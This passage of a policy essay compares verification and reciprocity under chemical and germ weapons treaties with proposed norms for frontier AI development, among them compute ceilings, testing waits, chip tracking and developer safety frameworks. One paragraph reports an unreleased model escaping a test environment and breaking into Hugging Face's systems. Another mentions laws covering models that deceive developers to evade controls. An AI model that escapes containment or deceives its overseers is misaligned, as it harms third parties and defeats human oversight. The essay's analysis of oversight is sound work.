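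The protocol therefore let states keep gas and germ weapons for retaliation. In February 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country still adhered to the protocol but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons on an aggressor's own soil if the aggressor used them. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion because it revealed that the Soviet Union had these weapons. But such a threat can deter only an enemy that knows the weapons exist.

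### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The main European armies all had gas in the Second World War, but none used it as a regular weapon in battle. General revulsion can't be the whole reason, since Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps. Brown's *Chemical Warfare* (1968) examined political, military, economic and psychological restraints on American policy, and later writers have argued about which kind mattered most.

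Fear of retaliation is the explanation with the best evidence. Some accounts credit Hitler's personal aversion to gas, which he had suffered as a corporal in the First World War, but Grunden and Tuovinen find it more likely that he feared retaliation or thought gas too awkward to use. Germany alone had nerve agents, which are far deadlier than chlorine, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had probably discovered them too, and this mistake helped keep Germany from using them.

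Japan's conduct is even stronger evidence, because the same army treated different enemies differently. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved the use of gas in southern China. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army chief of staff explicitly forbade the use of gas there. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), an extract from a history of Hirohito's reign, infers that the high command did not want to provoke Western countries that could retaliate.

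The same threat was less effective at protecting an ally. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that the United States would treat gas attacks on China as attacks on itself, but Japan's use of the more harmful gases there increased during 1942 and 1943. The Americans had too few chemical weapons in the Pacific to carry out the threat on a large scale, though the Japanese may not have known that. In the summer of 1944 Japan ordered its gas munitions back to rear depots so that no desperate unit could provoke full American retaliation by using them.

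The political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on the armies. Gas depended on the weather, contaminated ground that an attacker wanted to cross, and burdened the user's own troops with masks and protective clothing. Officers who planned to win by rapid advances saw little use for it, so they neglected it and were badly prepared to start a gas war. This explains why armies often had little temptation to use gas, but it explains the behavior of an army on the defensive less well. In 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed.

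Another political scientist, Richard Price, argues that a taboo had developed, a shared belief that gas was a weapon no civilised state would use. Gas caused only about 1% of military deaths in the First World War, so its deadliness can't explain why governments treated it differently from other weapons. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain it either, because Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities with explosives even though each could retaliate.

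American policy in 1945 is some evidence for the taboo. Germany had surrendered, and Japan had little ability to retaliate and had itself used gas in China. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Yet when General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas in the invasion of Japan, the proposal was rejected on moral and policy grounds. This evidence is limited, because the Americans kept stockpiling gas for the invasion and the war ended before the invasion could test their restraint. They also dropped two atomic bombs, so any moral objection was to gas in particular, not to killing civilians.

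Governments that wanted a limit on gas still had to agree on the same one. The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observes that they could have agreed to use gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Any of these limits would have raised questions of how much, where and when, which enemies could hardly settle during a war. The rule "no gas" avoided those questions. In another passage, reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling adds that the protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, under threat of retaliation, but does not itself explain their restraint.

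These explanations can all be partly right. In the earlier model's terms, military reluctance and the taboo lowered the temptation to break the rule, retaliation increased the penalty for breaking it, and the rule's simplicity kept false alarms rare.

### Enemies who could not answer

Where an enemy had no gas, the other restraints were often too weak. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the protocol before Italian aircraft began spraying mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in the winter of 1935–36. Italy called this a reprisal for the killing of a captured airman. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with, and the League of Nations' sanctions left out oil, which the Italian army needed most.

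Japan secretly began making poison gas in 1929, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. Counts of its gas attacks in China range from about 900 to about 2,100. After the war the Allies prosecuted no Japanese leader for them. Grunden and Tuovinen attribute this to a deal in which the United States gave Shiro Ishii, the head of Japan's germ warfare programme, immunity in exchange for his research data. The American military chiefs feared that a gas trial would reveal the deal.

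Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988, although both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. UN experts confirmed in 1984 that Iranian soldiers had gas injuries, and in 1986 they named Iraq as the user. The Security Council condemned the attacks but imposed no sanctions, and several of its members preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. Iraq kept using gas until the war ended.

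In all of these wars the victims knew what had happened to them and complained publicly, so better detection would have changed little. Ethiopia, China and Iran had no way to punish the other side.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

According to Grunden and Tuovinen, Ishii read the Japanese delegation's report on the protocol and reasoned that governments would not have banned germ weapons unless they were effective. He used this argument to persuade the army to fund his research.

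The 1972 convention was supposed to stop such research before it produced a weapon. The United States had renounced germ weapons in November 1969, and Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site checks, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

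At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its germ weapons programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. *Biohazard*, the memoir of Biopreparat's former deputy head Ken Alibek, calls the programme the largest and most advanced of its kind in the world. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production before a major war, and together they could have made thousands of tons of germ agents within a year. An inspector who only counted finished weapons would have missed that capacity.

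Part of the Soviet motive was domestic. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, saw weapons as the way to get money for modern research. Zilinskas repeats a possibly apocryphal remark attributed to Ovchinnikov, that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

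Ovchinnikov probably also argued that the Americans would apply genetic engineering to weapons. American agencies had made this easier to believe by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Moscow falsely that the United States still had a secret germ weapons programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, wrote that this false belief may have led the Soviets to expand anthrax production greatly. Leitenberg nevertheless concludes from interviews with former officials that the deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since a government already set on cheating may still adjust how much it produces. Without inspections, the United States had no simple way to prove that it had ended its programme.

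Outsiders got their best early clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. This cover story was hard to disprove from abroad because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes an "information war" between those who believed the outbreak was natural and those who did not. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth thirteen years after the accident.

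The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main research institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew of it, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and promised to close it, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. That September Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled over the details until the talks collapsed in 1996. Western governments gained access to many of the civilian sites by paying to convert them to peaceful work. But *Nuclear blindness*, a 1999 overview, still asked what had become of the military facilities,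 the production plans and the seed cultures. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

### The checking protocol that failed in 2001

After these revelations, members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol for checking compliance. The draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that amendments could not fix it, and the negotiations stopped.

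American officials argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, emphasise the worry about proprietary information. The technical objection also had merit, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a small laboratory can clean up before a visit. But the Soviet programme had large plants, where inspectors might have found production capacity that no civilian business could explain. Inspections would also have made that capacity more expensive to hide and required more people to keep quiet. It is harder to judge whether that benefit outweighed the loss of secrets than either side suggested.

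### Inspectors for chemical weapons

States did accept inspectors for chemical weapons under the 1993 convention, which covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. The Trench traces this approach, called the general purpose criterion, to League of Nations committees that worked out the details after the Geneva Protocol. A government can't escape the ban by inventing a new gas, but inspectors sometimes have to judge what a chemical is for as well as what it is, because a waterworks can legally store the same chlorine that is banned in bombs.

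The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks declared factories and stockpiles. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. For undeclared sites, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, which cannot refuse and may get as little as twelve hours' notice. No government demanded one in the first quarter-century of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may have feared embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, or a demand to inspect their own sites in return.

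Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but it had not declared everything. In April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the government responsible. Other attacks used chlorine. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

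In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to formally accuse Syria of possessing and using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Syria lost its voting rights in the organisation the following year, a mild penalty for a government fighting to survive.

The inspectors deprived Syria of most of its declared arsenal, which the Geneva Protocol could not have done. They had also found gaps in Syria's declaration, but the clearest evidence that Syria still had sarin came from the victims of its sarin attacks.

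### Breaches without a victim

A soldier blistered by mustard gas knows that somebody has broken the rule on use, but people outside a weapons programme may not learn that it has broken a rule on development unless there is an accident, a defector or an attack. Even then, the evidence may arrive after the cheat has gained the advantage the rule was meant to prevent.

Even a low chance of detection can deter cheating. In the earlier illustration of two states keeping a rule, a 6% chance per round was enough. If outsiders had a 6% chance each year of exposing the Soviet programme, the programme would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of staying hidden for the 17 years from 1972 to 1989. The long concealment therefore doesn't prove that discovery was too unlikely to deter. But the illustration assumed a heavy, lasting penalty, and the actual response was mostly private complaints.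 The United States and Britain did not restart their own germ weapons programmes. They had nuclear weapons and saw little need for germ weapons, and they probably did not want to damage Gorbachev while he was making concessions elsewhere.

How much of this applies to AI depends partly on what outsiders can see. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco observes that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles, while algorithms leave few physical traces. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training the most capable models, unlike running a germ laboratory, takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure.

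Governments have become less willing to accept inspection of weapons of any kind. At an Uppsala University research event in April 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021. Their paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), found that nearly 40% provided for no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

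The count weights minor and major agreements equally, and some of the drop may be because inspectors already covered nuclear material and chemical weapons by 2000. But that existing coverage can't explain the failure on germ weapons. Wan and colleagues conclude that the most durable inspection systems arose when adversaries stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to discover it.

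One proposal for autonomous weapons is that willing states go ahead without the major powers, as they did with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. That ban attracted 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. A similar treaty could stigmatise autonomous weapons, but it would give nobody the right to inspect the countries most likely to build them.

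## Norms on AI development and what outsiders can check

At the start of December 2026, most rules on how companies build advanced AI were voluntary promises, duties to publish information, or bills that the US Congress had not passed. No agreement let one government inspect another's AI work.

### What developers have promised

Developers' safety frameworks usually cover dangers such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish such frameworks. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below limits it would set itself. No outside body has the job of checking these promises, and a company may withhold details that would reveal commercial secrets.

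In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers could really tell whether companies were following their own commitments. The groups were lobbying for regulation, but their complaint is fair, because outsiders who read a published framework learn only what the company has promised.

Later that month six companies signed an accord at the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether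 to make the framework binding. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements:

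- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors;
- measures to pace the most advanced development.

The proposal includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which would give people time to study the stronger model before its work influenced its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside the company.

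### State laws and the bills in Congress

Publishing a safety framework is no longer purely voluntary. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described two bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that would require large developers to publish their security measures and their methods for assessing and reducing risk. Both are now law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on this kind of rule, even among people who disagree about regulating AI more strictly. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents.

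Three bills before Congress would do more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government can demand:

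- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, including use by the company's own staff.

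The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into building a model. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

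None of this is close to becoming law. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026). If a testing rule were enacted, it would also need people to carry it out. In assessing one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It added that government testing could be practical while there are only about five frontier developers.

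Enforcement depends heavily on how a rule is worded. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares how the state laws and an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, define the incidents developers must report. The state laws generally require that someone was harmed, while the federal draft does not. But the state laws cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, which the federal draft leaves out. The theft of a model, if it injured nobody, might therefore count as an incident under the federal draft but not under the state laws, so two honest developers could disagree about whether they had anything to report.

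### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they made AI part of their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

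Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel might keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not let either check what the other tells it.

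Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that competition over AI would not affect this agreement, which is probably true because the agreement does not limit the models either country can build.

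In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that China and the US should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Their talks would then cover developers' own conduct, which is much harder to check.

### What leaves a trace

Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The data centres that house them show up in satellite images, the chips need a lot of electricity, and few companies can make them. A foreign government can therefore roughly estimate a country's computing power without anyone's permission.

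Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. From outside, a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look like one that answers customers' questions. An improved algorithm may exist only in a few files and in the memories of the people who wrote it. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research doesn't have to buy equipment or announce anything. A developer can also hide small training runs among a data centre's ordinary work.

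*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are learning to link many smaller sites into a single training run. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors could start counting them at the factory.

Recent events suggest that even tracking chips is difficult. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, formerly Nvidia's chief executive, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang testified that he had not known about it. If the allegation is true, Nvidia lost track of where some of its own chips went. China is also trying to build its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the most advanced Nvidia chips they could buy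 with a licence. He thought China was probably many years behind. But the more chips China makes for itself, the less outsiders will be able to learn about its computing power from foreign sales records.

### Checking how the chips are used

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. A verifier has to check that a state's declared uses of computing power are what the state says they are, and that the state has no large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The second check is needed because even a perfect test of every declared model would miss a dangerous one running elsewhere.

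Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a protected record of their activity for confidential analysis | A state may not trust chips made by its rival, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
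| Sensors outside the chips | Meters estimate total computing from signs such as power use, and a trusted computer repeats samples of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and both sides need a computer they trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff have a protected way to report violations | Everyone who knows may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
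| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm what an agency claims |

The last three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and devices until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even a complete system would not cover smaller projects.

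Combining weak methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 20% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year. If each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%. But a government that confines the project to a few loyal people weakens all three methods at once. AI may make this easier, because when AI agents do more of the research, fewer people need to know about it, and so fewer could defect as the director who exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme did.

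The sensor layer relies on compute accounting. The owner of a data centre declares what its chips have done, and the verifier confirms as much of this as possible, then checks whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the verifier can account for 95% of their time. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running constantly. If a forbidden training run needs 10,000 chips for a month, the unexplained time would take 20 months to add up to one such run.

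But twenty similar data centres that pooled their unexplained time could finish the run in one month, or in two weeks if a better algorithm halved the computing needed. The true danger is smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because scattered chip time is less useful than a solid block. Still, the arithmetic shows why Scher and Thiergart list distributed training and improvements in algorithms among the core difficulties, and why they think inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites.

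### Letting inspectors in instead of waiting for technology

Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they discuss need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. If a treaty required states to disclose where their chips are, for instance, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Such inspections could begin immediately and resemble what nuclear inspectors already do.

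The technical alternative is for each chip to prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. A chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must therefore be within 300 kilometres of the server. No inspector would have to enter the building, and the owner could keep the exact address secret. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

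Access also makes a ceiling on training easier to check. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre had divided its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data a big training run needs. The inspectors would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think dividing the chips this way would take only minor changes to existing equipment.

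They are less hopeful about checking what a model can do. The verifier has to be sure it is testing the model the developer uses, and neither side wants to hand over its secrets. Some chips can already seal off an area where only code approved by both sides can run, but a determined government may be able to break the seal. Even with perfect seals, tests are not yet good enough to detect many of the properties that matter. Baker and colleagues also point out that verifying compliance with any technical rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer.

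Scher and Thiergart's optimism also depends on governments badly wanting an agreement. Inspectors who can enter a building may learn a rival's secrets, and fear of this helped defeat the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. A government unwilling to take this risk can, perhaps sincerely, call for better technology first. Intrusive visits can therefore substitute for less intrusive devices only if governments accept the visits while those devices are still being developed.

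### Seven norms compared

The table assumes today's technology, and the times are rough judgments.

| Norm | Who can breach it | What trace a breach leaves | Who would see it, and how soon | Is it a bright line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | A developer | A public model with no outside test report | Anyone, within days of release | Yes on whether a test took place, no on whether it was good enough |
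| A 60 to 90 day wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | A developer, or one of its research teams | Records of internal use, and perhaps unusually fast progress later | Embedded evaluators, within days; rivals, months later or never | The number of days is clear, but "much stronger" and "helps build" are not |
| A ceiling on training compute | A developer or state with thousands of chips | Chip purchases, power use and computing records | Inspectors, within weeks; foreign intelligence, perhaps months later; possibly nobody if the run is spread over many sites | Fairly close, if everyone counts the same way |
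| Incident reporting | A developer, or staff who keep quiet | Internal records, witnesses and sometimes victims | Staff, at once; others, only if a victim or whistleblower speaks | No, because the definition of an incident is open to dispute |
| Protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model | A developer with poor security | Gaps in security, and sometimes signs of a theft | Auditors, at their next visit; others, when a stolen copy turns up, if it does | No, because adequate security is a matter of judgment |
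| Publication of a safety framework | A developer | A missing or outdated document | Anyone, at once | Yes on publication, no on whether the developer follows it |
| Human control of nuclear launch | A government with nuclear weapons | Changes inside secret command systems | Almost nobody before a launch or a serious accident | Simple to state, but outsiders can't see a breach |

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest of these norms to check, but it restricts developers least. The 60 to 90 day wait would restrict them much more, but outsiders could see very little of the conduct it governs, partly because the wait, like incident reporting, concerns what happens inside a company before the public sees anything. A rule on testing before release has the same gap if a company uses a model only internally, so the SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use.

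Whether a norm can be checked also depends on who is checking. An American evaluator inside an American company could see within days that researchers had started using a new model too early. The Chinese government would have to rely on the evaluator's report, and might suspect that the American government had dictated it. So the wait could work as a rule for companies under a single regulator but be nearly impossible for rival states to verify. A ceiling on training compute suits an international agreement better, because some of the evidence is visible from abroad.

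A fixed ceiling on computing becomes less effective each year because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. To hold ability steady, a government would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would require new negotiations and extend the ban to smaller, less visible training runs. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it use more computing when it answers. Existing thresholds avoid some of these problems because crossing them has milder consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer that crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes on extra duties but does not have to stop.

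Simpler wording would bring some of the other norms closer to bright lines. The wait could apply to every new model above a certain size, starting on the day the developer registers it with an evaluator, so nobody would have to decide whether the model was "much stronger" than the last one. But the rule would also delay harmless models and give developers a reason to keep new ones just under the size limit. "No gas" was a similarly crude rule, but armies that had little use for gas gave up little by following it. Developers would lose more from a crude rule because they want to use their new models right away.

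Human control of nuclear launch is hard to verify because all the relevant equipment is inside secret military systems, which is the opposite of the problem with a compute ceiling. Presidents Xi and Biden still affirmed the norm in November 2024, with no provision for checking it. Few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. A government that feared an enemy would kill its leaders in a first strike might see some advantage in automatic retaliation. But most governments have little temptation to break the norm, so it can survive with very little verification. A developer that secretly skips a 90-day wait could gain up to three months on rivals that observe it, so a norm of waiting would need much better checking.

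## Whether reciprocity can hold AI developers and states to a norm

An army that suffered a gas attack could reply with gas. The equivalent for AI is less obvious, because most proposed norms require developers to hold back, and a rival that stops holding back does not directly hurt the violator. A developer or state could respond by resuming a training run it had paused, dropping a safeguard, cutting off the violator's chips, or sabotaging its work. To restore compliance, the response has to harm the violator and end when the violator complies again. The violator also has to recognise it as a response rather than a new breach.

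### What a response in kind would be

Resuming a paused training run mainly takes away the violator's head start. The threat to resume is useful, because cheating gains a developer little if its rivals will restart within days, but carrying it out is much less useful. An army that retaliates with gas can later stop using it, but a developer can't forget how it built a more capable model, so any new agreement would have to start from a more dangerous level. Resuming also harms the developers that kept the rule, because if one of five cheats and the other four resume, those four are now racing each other too.

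Threatening to drop a safeguard is even weaker. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring constant automated monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skipped it could do about a fifth more training with the same chips. OpenAI could cancel that advantage by dropping its own monitoring, but the rival would be no worse off than if both had kept it, and two companies would be training models without monitoring instead of one.

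Cutting off chips would hurt a violator directly, and a government can resume sales when the violator complies. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. But the United States already restricts these sales for reasons unrelated to any AI agreement. In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips, and China's commerce ministry condemned the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). If the United States withholds chips whatever China does, it can't withhold them to punish a breach.

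Baker and colleagues suggest an approach closer to reciprocity. If a verifier could check how exported chips are being used, the United States could replace bans on whole countries with sales that depend on what the buyer does with the chips. A Chinese company that cheated could then lose access to them. How much that loss would matter is uncertain, because Chinese companies have ordered few of the most advanced chips they are already allowed to buy.

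Companies in one country have a better option than retaliation, because a regulator can fine or stop the violator without punishing the others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours combining collective action among developers with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. Even the voluntary collective action looks hard to achieve. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had taken staff through three proposals for pacing AI, and predicted that the company would soon find out how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

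### Breaches that mostly harm other people

Retaliation also requires someone who wants to retaliate. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Hugging Face had no frontier training run to resume in retaliation, and OpenAI's main competitors had suffered no direct harm. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold in response to its own models' abilities and conduct, not to a rival's threat.

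Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer skips a safety test, causing 100 units of expected harm worldwide, 1 of which falls on a rival. If punishing the developer would do the rival 5 units of harm, the rival will do nothing, even though everyone together would gain from the punishment. Civilians and prisoners in war had the same problem because they depended on others to retaliate for them. Roosevelt's threat to retaliate for gas attacks on China did not stop the attacks.

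Breaking a norm on the pace of development puts rivals at a disadvantage, which gives them strong reason to respond if they find out. Reciprocity therefore suits limits on pace better than safeguards for the public, although a skipped waiting period is among the hardest breaches for outsiders to detect.

The harm to third parties also weakens the case for holding back alone. Baker and colleagues give the example of an insecure AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If a rival builds such a system anyway, a state that refrains puts itself at a disadvantage and removes little of the danger. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reasoned similarly about his own job in a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). If he deliberately held up training, he wrote, "other companies' models would develop all the same".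 *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes the same pressure on companies and countries not to slow down unilaterally.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Three leading developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but its *Path to Astra* still applied the existing one to a new model on 1 September.

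The table sets their wording beside the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, which had one of the old "if all" clauses.

| Text | Condition | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention, 1907 | Every state in the war has joined | The rules apply "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
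| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead | It will delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All relevant competitors can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk | It will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Similar models are public and have few safeguards | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" |

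Anthropic's second promise is the closest to the Hague clause, because it stops applying if even one competitor is careless. If each of five such competitors had a 5% chance a year of falling short, the chance that at least one did would be about 23% a year. Both of Anthropic's promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Neither promise requires a delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

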